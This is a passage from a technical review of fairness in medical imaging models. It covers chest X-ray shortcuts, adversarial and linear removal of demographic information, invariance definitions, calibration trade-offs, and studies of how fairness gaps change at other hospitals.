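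Suppose a model with a single threshold detects 80% of disease in front-to-back images and 60% in back-to-front ones. With the shares above, and if sick patients have the same mix of views as everyone else, it would detect 75% of disease in White patients and 73% in Hispanic patients, even if race had no effect on how it read either kind of image. Giving each view its own threshold, set to detect 75% of disease, would close this gap without requiring the hospital to know anyone's race or the developer to remove anything from the images. But the gap is only two percentage points, so a much larger one would need other causes.

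Lotfinia and colleagues' results also suggest that the view is only part of the explanation. The researchers compared false positive rates between racial groups for 117 chest X-ray models. Within hospitals, the rates differed significantly in 114 models. When the comparison was also limited to images with the same view, the rates still differed in 102.

Differences between hospitals can also look like differences between racial groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled their data, AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 of the 117 models, but no model showed a significant difference within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. All of the Hispanic test patients came from one of these hospitals and most of the Asian patients from the other. The models may still have ranked patients better in some groups than in others, because differences are harder to detect in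 smaller groups, but the result is a good reason to report each hospital separately.

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs is a simple way to remove side markers and image edges, the cues that misled the covid-19 models. Sutariya and Petersen tried this with a network trained at one hospital, then measured how well a classifier could recognise race from the network's representation. At a second hospital, cropping lowered the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUROC for diagnosis fell only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUROC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis to 0.696.

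Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the risk of racial bias without a loss of accuracy. The evidence that cropping makes diagnosis fairer is weaker than the evidence that it makes race harder to recognise. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital, but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 at the first, where cropping had not made race harder to recognise.

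## Training a model to hide demographic information, and what that guarantees

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs does not remove information about a patient's race or sex in the lungs themselves. Developers can remove more by changing the network's representation, the list of numbers it uses to make its prediction. If nobody could tell a patient's group from the representation, nobody could tell it from the prediction either.

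A model that hides the group completely will flag the same share of people in every group. Its error rates may still differ between groups, and they must differ if the model is useful and the disease it predicts is more common in one group than in another.

### Training against an adversary

The usual method adds an opponent to training. An encoder g turns a person's features x into a representation, and a classifier h predicts the outcome y from it. A third network, the adversary k, tries to guess the person's group a from the same representation. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, give an objective of this form:

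min over g and h, max over k, of E[L(y, h(g(x))) − λL(a, k(g(x)))],

where E is the average over the training data and λ sets how much hiding the group counts relative to predicting the outcome. The adversary makes this quantity large by guessing the group well. The encoder and classifier make it small by predicting the outcome well and making the group hard to guess.

*Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes training that alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds the encoder fixed and adjusts the adversary to guess the group better. It then holds the adversary fixed and adjusts the encoder and classifier to predict the outcome better and make the adversary's guesses worse.

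*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a way to train the encoder and the adversary in one pass. Training algorithms calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), then move the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. If increasing an encoder weight would lower the adversary's loss, the reversed gradient pushes that weight down instead. Training should end at what *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) calls a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the adversary can improve its own objective by changing only its own weights.

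The developer can then discard the adversary. Unlike regressing out a confound, this method does not require the group of each new patient.

Training often fails to hide the demographic group. Balunović and colleagues ran it 100 times on a small artificial dataset for which a perfect solution exists, and it rarely succeeded. Even when the adversary used in training cannot predict the group, a different one may be able to. On a standard dataset for predicting income, one adversarial method reduced the training adversary's accuracy at predicting the group to 50%, but a new adversary reached 85% after some simple preprocessing of the representation.

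The adversary's position in the network also matters. Klochkov and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits on striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes revealed the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. With an adversary only at the last layer before the prediction, one network reached 84% accuracy. Adding a second adversary at a much wider middle layer raised this to about 98%.

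### Matching, flows and linear erasure

Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a penalty on the distance between the groups' representations. A simple penalty compares the groups' averages. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common choice, compares the averages of many functions of the representation, so it can also detect differences in spread or shape.

Normalising flows make it possible to calculate how well *any* adversary could do. A flow is an encoder that can be run backwards, so each representation corresponds to exactly one input. If the developer knows how common each input is in a group, the flow gives the exact density of each representation in that group. The best possible adversary guesses whichever group has the higher density. With groups of equal size, its accuracy is

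(1 + Δ)/2,

where Δ is the statistical distance between the groups' representations, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they do not overlap.

Balunović and colleagues train one flow for each group to make Δ small. On the income data, they calculated that an adversary could predict the group with at most 61% accuracy, and one they trained reached 60%. Income predictions were 84% accurate, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods. The calculated limit is accurate only if the density estimates are, and densities are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as images. The method also requires each new person's group to choose the right flow.

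Linear erasure edits the representation of a network that has already been trained. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same in every group. To make the averages equal with the smallest possible change, it uses the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where x is now the representation. W rescales the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the part that covaries with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part.

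For example, suppose a representation has two uncorrelated components, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariances with the group are 0.15 and 0.20, so the direction to remove is (0.6, 0.8). A person at (1, 2) lies 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 units along it. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the person to (−0.32, 0.24). The method removes the same direction for everyone, so it can edit a new patient's representation without knowing their group. But as with Aliverti and colleagues' method, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the group.

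### Measuring what remains with a probe

A probe is a new classifier that a developer trains to predict a person's demographic group from the finished representation. The developer freezes the encoder, trains the probe on some people and tests it on others. An AUROC of 0.5 means this probe cannot recover the group.

The accuracy of the best possible probe also limits how unequally a model can flag the groups. Suppose a model flags 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing "A" for everyone flagged and "B" for everyone else is correct for 60% of each group, so the model's decisions work as a probe with 60% accuracy. If no probe can exceed 60%, then no model using the representation can flag the two groups at rates more than 20 percentage points apart. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves a tight bound of this kind. But a developer knows only the best probe tried so far, and a stronger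 one might show that a larger gap is possible.

A probe score above 0.5 is not evidence that a model uses the group as a shortcut. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, disease status alone predicts the group with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe on a model that diagnoses the disease perfectly can therefore reach at least 0.60.

A low probe score can also be misleading. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 19,237 chest X-rays to test whether a representation could hide the presence of a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with such a tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.89. After linear erasure, a probe scored below 0.89 across all patients, but the tube could still be detected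 among patients with the same diagnosis. Developers therefore need to test probes within each outcome as well as across everyone.

### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

In Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, these two tests correspond to two definitions of hiding the group. Write z for the representation. Marginal invariance requires it to have the same distribution in every group:

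p(z | a) = p(z).

Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same true outcome:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y).

Marginal invariance implies demographic parity. The predicted risk is a function of z, so if z has the same distribution in every group, the predicted risk does too. The same share of people in each group then has a predicted risk above any common threshold.

Class-conditional invariance implies equalised odds by the same argument, applied separately to sick and healthy people. The share of sick people the model flags is the same in every group, and so is the share of healthy people it flags. Both arguments hold only if neither the classifier nor the threshold depends on the group.

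A developer can train for class-conditional invariance by giving the adversary the true outcome as well as the representation, as in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). Information that only shows who is ill then doesn't help the adversary predict the group. For linear erasure, He and colleagues propose removing only the representation's covariance with group membership among people with the same outcome. On the chest X-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost to ordinary linear erasure.

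The two kinds of invariance conflict when outcome rates differ. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, satisfying equalised odds. In group A, where 30% are ill, it flags 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of people. In group B, where 10% are ill, it flags 17%. In general, the difference in the share flagged is

(difference in outcome rates) × (share of sick people flagged − share of healthy people flagged).

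This is zero only if the outcome rates are equal or the model flags sick and healthy people equally often, which would make it useless for diagnosis.

An analysis by He and colleagues shows how marginal invariance produces unequal errors. Suppose sick people score 50 points higher than healthy people on average, in both groups. Group A's disease rate is 0.2 higher than group B's, which would normally raise its average score by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points relative to group B's. To cancel this difference, the model must score people in group A 10 points lower than people in group B with the same disease status. Sick people in group A are then more likely to fall below the threshold, and healthy people in group B are more likely to exceed it.

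Marginal invariance also depends on the outcome rates in the population where the developer established it. Each group's representations are a mixture of those of its sick and healthy members, so changing the share who are ill in one group changes the mixture. Class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change, as long as sick and healthy people in each group look the same as before. Parikh and colleagues tested this by training on data with equal outcome rates across groups and then making the rates unequal. The difference between groups in the share flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal invariance. With class-conditional invariance, the equalised-odds gap, which measures how far the groups' error rates differ, stayed small (0.05 before the change and 0.03 after).

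Class-conditional invariance can also obscure disease severity. If men with a disease tend to have more severe cases than women with it, the representation must hide that difference. The same values could then represent severe disease in a man and mild disease in a woman.

### Why both conflict with calibration

If a model is calibrated in a group, its average predicted risk for that group equals the share of people in it who have the outcome. Marginal invariance makes the average prediction the same in every group, so if 30% of one group and 10% of another are ill, the model cannot be calibrated in both.

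For class-conditional invariance, the conflict follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of disease at a predicted risk r are

[p(r | sick) / p(r | healthy)] × [share who are ill / share who are healthy].

Class-conditional invariance makes the likelihood ratio equal in both groups, but the prior odds of disease are 3/7 in group A and 1/9 in group B. If a certain prediction is four times as common among sick people as among healthy people, the odds of disease given that prediction are 12/7 in group A, a risk of 63%, and 4/9 in group B, a risk of 31%. No single risk estimate can be right for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof implies that only perfect prediction avoids this conflict.

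A similar conflict applies to yes-or-no decisions. In the earlier example with equalised odds, 31 of every 100 people in group A are flagged, and 24 of those 31 (77%) are ill. In group B, 17 of every 100 are flagged, and 8 of those 17 (47%) are ill. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) cites a theorem that if two groups have different outcome rates, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier cannot have equalised odds and also make a flag equally reliable in both groups.

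Equal error rates at one threshold are a weaker requirement than class-conditional invariance, which constrains the whole distribution of scores. Parikh and colleagues note that calibrated scores can produce equal error rates once a threshold turns them into decisions. A developer who needs both calibrated scores and equal error rates might therefore do better to adjust the decisions than to train the model to hide group membership.

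### The smallest possible error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon also proved a lower limit on the errors of any model that satisfies demographic parity, whatever method produced it. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of two groups that have the outcome, and let s be the share of each group that the model flags. In the first group, the number of people flagged differs from the number who are ill by at least |π₀ − s| of the group. Even if the flags overlap with the illness as much as possible, the model must be wrong about that many people. The same applies to the second group, so the error rates e₀ and e₁ satisfy

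e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − s| + |s − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

With outcome rates of 30% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 20%. The table gives the best possible results for 100 people in each group.

| Share flagged in both groups | Errors in group A (30 ill) | Errors in group B (10 ill) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 missed | 0 |
| 20% | 10 missed | 10 false alarms |
| 30% | 0 | 20 false alarms |

A model can look fair by its error rate but make different kinds of errors in each group. Suppose it flags 20% of each group and has a 10% error rate in both. In group A, it misses a third of the sick people and gives no false alarms. In group B, it misses no sick people but gives false alarms to 11% of the healthy people.

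*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that, under demographic parity, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, here 10%. This limit does not determine which group has the higher error rate. If group B makes up only 5% of the population, flagging 30% of each group gives an overall error rate of 5% × 20% = 1%, compared with 10% for flagging 20% of each. A model trained to minimise average error under demographic parity would therefore make all its errors on the minority group.

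The bound allows a real model to reach demographic parity without becoming less accurate. For example, a model with an error rate of 15% in each group has error rates that sum to 30%, well above the minimum of 20%. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a real model loses.

### Tests on census records and chest X-rays

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two diagnoses from chest X-rays. They varied the difference in outcome rates between groups by removing people with the outcome from the group where it was less common. They mainly used fair normalising flows, at or near full strength, and ran each configuration three times.

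The Dutch data are census records of 60,420 people, and the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. Parikh and colleagues removed half of the women with such occupations from the data, leaving about 20% of women and 62% of men in high-level occupations. For the X-ray task, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs), they removed half of the images of women with the condition, leaving edema rates in the test data of about 21% for women and 31% for men.

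In the table, the probe scores are the highest AUROC that any of several probes reached when predicting sex, first across everyone and then among people with the same outcome. The calibration gap is how much the sexes differ in the average difference between actual outcome and predicted risk.

| | AUROC for outcome | Probe for sex: everyone / same outcome | Difference in share flagged | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
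|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data, baseline | 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.71 | 0.52 / 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema, baseline | 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

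On the Dutch data, marginal invariance achieved demographic parity but did badly on the other measures. The equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Predicted chances of a high-level occupation were on average 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 too low for men. Class-conditional invariance kept nearly all the predictive performance and slightly narrowed the equalised-odds gap.

Much of the performance lost under marginal invariance probably comes from the flow, although Parikh and colleagues attribute the loss to the bound. The bound allows an average error rate across the sexes as low as about 21%, but the model was wrong about 36% of people. For categorical data, a flow at full strength pairs men's and women's records by how common they are, even if their outcomes differ. When Parikh and colleagues made only the distribution of the final score the same for both sexes, the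 AUROC was 0.81 rather than 0.71. The equalised-odds gap was still 0.26, so the damage to fairness did not depend on the flow.

The results for class-conditional invariance are also less certain than they appear in the table. An appendix lists individual runs on the Dutch data with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly wider than the baseline's. On the income data, the gap falls from 0.28 to 0.08 in the main results but is 0.41 to 0.48 in the individual runs. Exact class-conditional invariance guarantees equalised odds, but it is unclear from these figures how closely the method approached exact invariance.

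On the X-rays, marginal invariance narrowed the equalised-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart. This is compatible with the theory, because the baseline had exaggerated the difference between the sexes. Edema was about 10 percentage points more common in men. If a model flags sick people 50 points more often than healthy people, equalised odds requires the share of men it flags to be about 5 points higher than the share of women. The difference was 15 points for the baseline and 1 point with marginal invariance. With marginal invariance at medium strength, the difference was 7 points and the equalised-odds gap was 0.02, so removing some information about sex helped, but removing more undid part of the gain.

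Calibration got worse throughout. The calibration gap for edema rose from 0.01 at baseline to 0.06 at medium strength and 0.10 at the strongest setting. At that setting, the model overestimated women's risk by 7 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3. A doctor reading the risk as a probability would be misled more often, even though the error rates had become more similar.

No method completely removed the information about sex in these experiments. Adversarial training left it almost intact on the X-rays, with probes for sex reaching about 0.95, but the equalised-odds gap for edema fell to 0.03. A narrower gap therefore doesn't prove that a network has removed this information. In a separate single-run comparison of 51 configurations on edema, linear erasure left the probe score at 0.96, the same as the baseline's. A few methods brought the score close to 0.5, but most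 of these clearly reduced diagnostic performance. One reduced the score to between 0.50 and 0.51, but the AUROC for edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.

Parikh and colleagues recommend that a model encode only as much demographic information as it needs to predict accurately, and they generally advise against marginal invariance when outcome rates differ between groups. They see no reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance, but warn that class-conditional invariance can close gaps by making predictions worse for the better-served group (levelling down).

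### Equalising prevalence instead

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the representation alone and correct the predictions. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model to the outcome rate of each group in the training data. If a shortcut created the difference between those rates, the model will be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Kina and Petersen therefore calibrate every group to the same outcome rate π*. They use the correction for prevalence described earlier, which multiplies a person's predicted odds by

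[π*/(1 − π*)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the outcome rate in that person's group.

Their example is pneumothorax and chest drains, the tubes used to treat it. Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain have pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without, and a model detects only the drain. It will predict 75% for everyone with a drain and 25% for everyone else. Calibrating both groups to 50% changes their odds from 3 and 1/3 to 1, so everyone gets the same prediction and the drain no longer affects it. If the model had also detected signs of the disease, those signs would still separate sick from healthy patients within each group.

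Kina and Petersen tested an image network on sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them, for whom using drains as a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.23, far below chance. Recalibrating its predictions raised this to 0.73, so the network had encoded signs of the disease that were not apparent in its original predictions. On patients for whom the shortcut gives the right answer, recalibration lowered the AUROC from nearly 1 to 0.73, as expected when a helpful but unreliable cue is removed. An adversarial method reached 0.69 on the first group and 0.68 on the second. With only 100 test images, it is uncertain whether recalibration is better than the adversarial method, but it is clearly better than no correction when the shortcut is wrong.

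Recalibration requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen also propose a training penalty that does not require this. It pushes the average score of sick people to be the same in every group, and likewise for healthy people. This is a much weaker condition than class-conditional invariance, which requires the whole distribution of representations to match.

They tested both versions only on chest drains. Using a common outcome rate for demographic groups would be harder to justify when the difference in rates is real. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, calibrating both to 20% would understate risk in group A and overstate it in group B. Parikh and colleagues tried the training penalty on the Dutch data. At high strength it made the average scores match, but the equalised-odds gap was 0.08, compared with 0.055 for the baseline in that test, and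 the calibration gap rose from 0.22 to 0.41. Error rates at a threshold depend on how the scores are spread around their averages, which the penalty does not control.

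## Whether hiding demographics keeps image models accurate and fair at other hospitals

The 2023 preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* found that hiding demographic information can narrow an image model's error gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, but that the gaps may reopen elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported the final results in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024).

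They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered every combination of four tasks, four demographic variables, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any finding. The demographic variables were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race.

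One of the six methods was baseline training. Two rebalanced the groups, one by resampling people and the other by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss. Two used an adversary to hide the group, one across everyone and the other among people with the same diagnosis. The last averaged the network's weights over training, which can help a model generalise but does not use group information.

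### Error gaps at the home hospital

Yang and colleagues measured gaps in underdiagnosis (calling sick people healthy) between the oldest and youngest adults, Black and White patients, women and men, and Black women and White men. With baseline training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points.

A linear probe trained on each network's representation measured how much demographic information the network encoded. Networks that encoded more about a demographic attribute had wider gaps between the corresponding groups. In models that detect the absence of any finding, the correlation between age encoding and the gap between age groups was 0.82. The equivalent correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect effusion, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect collapsed lung.

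A difference in disease rates between groups can produce both the encoding and the gaps, so these correlations do not show that the encoding caused the gaps. For example, a network that learns a disease is more common in old people will encode age and also miss more of the young people who are ill. When Yang and colleagues equalised disease rates across groups in the test data, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so differences in disease rates explain only part of the gaps.

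Several methods closed the gaps between demographic groups in test data from Boston. Baseline models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Adversarial training and giving extra weight to the worst-served group could each close that gap while keeping AUROC similar to the baseline.

Among models that predict the absence of any finding, those with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. This loss of calibration is expected from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. More of these models' positive predictions were also wrong.

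### Error gaps at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high one elsewhere, but error gaps were much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98, so a developer who narrowed the gap in Boston could expect to narrow it elsewhere. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and demographic variable, and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

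A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing labelled data from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice from Boston data alone. They first discarded models whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best baseline model. For each rule, they compared the chosen model's external gap with the smallest external gap of any model, and averaged the difference over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and demographic variable.

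Choosing the model that encoded demographics least led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of training methods, adversarial training across all patients had the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the evidence for this rule. A rank test on 42 results cannot produce a value that small. The researchers apparently ran the test on 1,000 resampled averages, and drawing more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller. The 42 combinations also overlap. Sixteen come from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. It is the only external dataset that records race, so the results for race depend on a single outside institution.

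It is also unclear why the rule works. Lotter found that the direction from which the X-ray was taken contributes to race recognition. A model that encodes less about race may therefore also depend less on how a hospital takes its X-rays, which could be why it helps at other hospitals.

Newer models still show large gaps between demographic groups on external data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in March 2025, used chest X-rays from Spain to test a model trained on images and text. It examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The underdiagnosis gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. Some estimates come from few patients. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points for multiple nodules, is based on 102 cases.

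### Separating the home gap from the effect of the move

Yang and colleagues split an external gap into the gap at home and the change in each group's error rate. If e is a group's error rate,

(e_A − e_B) outside = (e_A − e_B) at home + (change in e_A) − (change in e_B).

Their example is a baseline model trained at Stanford to detect the absence of any finding. At Stanford, the rates at which it called sick men and sick women healthy differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men. Moving the model had raised the rate by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and this 3.1-point difference accounts for almost the whole gap in Boston. A developer could not have prevented it by narrowing the gap at Stanford, because that gap was already close to zero.

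The formula is true of any model by simple arithmetic, so it shows where a gap arose but not why. Some of the increase may come from a different threshold rather than a poorer reading of women's X-rays. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using a rule that depends on how common the label is. About 10% of the Stanford images had no finding, compared with 40% of the Boston images.

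### Disease features, group features and three kinds of bias

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when hiding the group should improve accuracy. They divide the information in an image into disease-related features, X_Z, and group-related features, X_A. In a photograph of a mole, the first might be the mole itself and the second the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group-related features add nothing to the prediction once the disease-related ones are known:

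P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z),

where Y is the recorded diagnosis. They describe three ways in which a dataset can become biased.

| Kind of bias | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Doctors diagnose one group later, so its disease looks more advanced |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | The dataset has a larger share of sick people among men than among women |
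| Annotation | How people label the same disease | Hospitals that treat different groups use different diagnostic rules |

"Bias" here is a statistical term. A disease can really be more common in men, and it may then be right for a model to use that information. Jones and colleagues leave it to medical experts to judge whether such differences are real, and assume in their analysis that they are spurious.

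### Why removal cannot improve accuracy without a shift

Jones and colleagues define two aims for removal. It is effective if the baseline representation contains information about the group and the new one contains none. It is harmless if the new representation holds as much information about the diagnosis in the test data as the whole image does. They prove that removal cannot be both if the training and test data have the same distribution:

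1. A representation with no information about the group can depend only on disease-related features.
2. With enough data, baseline training uses group-related features only if they improve prediction. If removal is effective, these features must have improved prediction in the training data, so the training data are biased.
3. The image's information about the diagnosis is I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z). The first term is what the disease-related features provide, and the second is what the group-related features add. A representation that depends only on X_Z cannot contain the second part, so removal is harmless only if that part is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
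4. If the two distributions are the same, they cannot be biased in training and unbiased in testing.

Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have a disease. A sign on the X-ray appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people of either sex. Among people with the sign, the risk is 73% for men and 31% for women. Two models each flag anyone whose risk they put above 50%. The model that uses both the sign and sex flags men with the sign but no women. The model that uses only the sign gives everyone who has it a risk of 57% and flags them all. A second hospital, where 25% of each sex have the disease, then uses both models unchanged.

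| | Errors among 200 people, home | Errors among 200 people, new hospital | Sick men / women missed, both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the sign and sex | 30 | 45 | 20% / 100% |
| Uses only the sign | 40 | 40 | 20% / 20% |

At the original hospital, a model that ignores sex makes ten more errors than one that uses it, as the theorem implies, but it eliminates the gap in missed disease between men and women. At the new hospital, where sex no longer predicts the disease, ignoring sex also reduces the total number of errors.

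The theorem assumes, in step 2, that there is enough training data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on too few images may pick up useless group information, and that removing it might then help.

Step 1 is too strong. Suppose that a disease is equally common in men and women, and that a feature is 5 units higher in women whether or not they are ill. Subtracting 5 from women's values hides sex without losing any information about the disease. The new representation still depends on group-related features, because the network needs them to identify women. Removal can therefore be harmless even without a shift. It would still not beat baseline training with unlimited data, since a baseline network could learn the same subtraction. The practical conclusion therefore still holds that, without a shift, removal does not improve the accuracy of a well-trained model.

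### The 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues tested their theory on two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal photographs, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and demographic variable. For each combination, they trained networks on the original data and on three altered versions, one for each kind of bias. To make the altered versions, they took half of the sick people in one group (women, non-White patients, people over 60 or people with darker skin) and blurred their images, dropped them from the data or relabelled them as healthy. They left the test data unaltered. They trained networks on each version with a baseline method and two adversarial methods, five times each, for a total of 660 networks (11 × 4 × 3 × 5).

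When the training data were also unaltered, adversarial training across everyone made no difference or lowered accuracy, for both groups in all 11 combinations. With biased training data, the result depended on the kind of bias and on how easily a classifier can recognise a person's group from the image (separability). *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for recognising the group across 11 such combinations.

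Removing demographic information helped most with presentation bias and groups that were easy to separate. It raised accuracy in the group with blurred images and preserved it in the other. It gave little benefit with prevalence or annotation bias. When groups were hard to separate, removal made predictions clearly worse for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that group and disease features are more entangled in that case, so removing the group features damages the disease features. The adversary that accounts for diagnosis showed the same pattern.

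Adversarial training may have worked against presentation bias partly because the researchers simulated that bias with blur. They blurred only images of sick people in the altered group, so blur was a cue to both the disease and the group. An adversary that penalised information about the group would also have penalised the use of blur. Later diagnosis, a more realistic form of presentation bias, changes the appearance of the disease itself. Removing that difference could be harder and reduce performance more.

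The experiments also treat the original datasets as unbiased, although real datasets already contain differences between groups. Jones and colleagues point out that better tests are hard to arrange, because researchers rarely know all the biases in their data and anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead.

Separability also affects who is harmed by wrong labels. Suppose doctors record half of the sick women as healthy but label all the men correctly. If a network can recognise sex, it will learn to halve its risk estimates for women. If it cannot, and equal numbers of men and women are ill, it will lower its estimates for everyone by a quarter, and comparing the two groups will not reveal the problem. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found this pattern in models that outline structures in images. In that study, suppressing the group signal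 did no better than baseline training and sometimes caused levelling down. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, found that a group's relative size has an effect on fairness distinct from that of separability.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training could close gaps between groups at the hospital where a model was trained and performed best at other hospitals, whereas Jones and colleagues call it futile without a distribution shift and often harmful with one. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the measures they used. Jones and colleagues compared each group's accuracy with its accuracy under baseline training, while Yang and colleagues compared the groups with each other. In the example with the X-ray sign, removing demographic information increases errors at the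 original hospital but closes the gap between groups, so both results can be true of the same model. Yang and colleagues' fairer models also had poorer calibration and precision, which is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem does not apply to Yang and colleagues' external tests, because the training and test data came from different hospitals. The hospitals differed in how common each finding was, overall and within groups, and in how the images looked. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, introduced one known difference at a time. Their most favourable case, with highly separable groups and a difference in appearance, is probably the closest to chest X-rays from different hospitals, in which a network can recognise sex and race very well. The good external results for adversarial training are therefore compatible with both studies.

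The two studies also chose their models differently. Jones and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for each method on all datasets. Yang and colleagues trained each method with 12 settings and selected from the resulting models, which gives a method more chances to produce a good model. Their finding about models that encode the least demographic information is therefore about which trained model to select, and does not show that removing more information from a given model would make it fairer elsewhere.

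Neither study shows that the networks had lost all information about the group. Yang and colleagues used only a linear probe, and Jones and colleagues checked only the adversary used in training. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits reported in earlier work came from incomplete removal. That would fit their results for edema, where partial removal narrowed the gap more than stronger removal did.

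When several candidate models have similar accuracy and calibration, a developer can reasonably prefer the one that encodes the least demographic information. This is a weaker recommendation than training every model to hide demographics, and the developer still needs to measure each group's errors at the new hospital.

New methods have not settled this question. *Stride-Net* (2026) notes that earlier methods often improved fairness on one dataset but not on another, and reports consistent improvements with its own. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports smaller disparities on four tasks, all from CheXpert. Improvement within one dataset is weak evidence of improvement at other hospitals, because disparities in Boston poorly predicted those elsewhere.

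### Encoding a group and using it

A network can encode a person's group without using it to predict disease. Suppose the network's last step computes a score w · z, where z is the representation and w is a list of weights. Let d be the difference between two groups' average representations among people with the same diagnosis. Their average scores then differ by w · d. If d is (0, 3), a probe may easily detect the group from the second number in z. With weights (1, 0), the score doesn't depend on that number, so the groups have the same average score. With weights (1, 0.2), the averages differ by 0.6. A probe's accuracy therefore isn't enough to determine the error gap between the groups, because the gap also depends on w.

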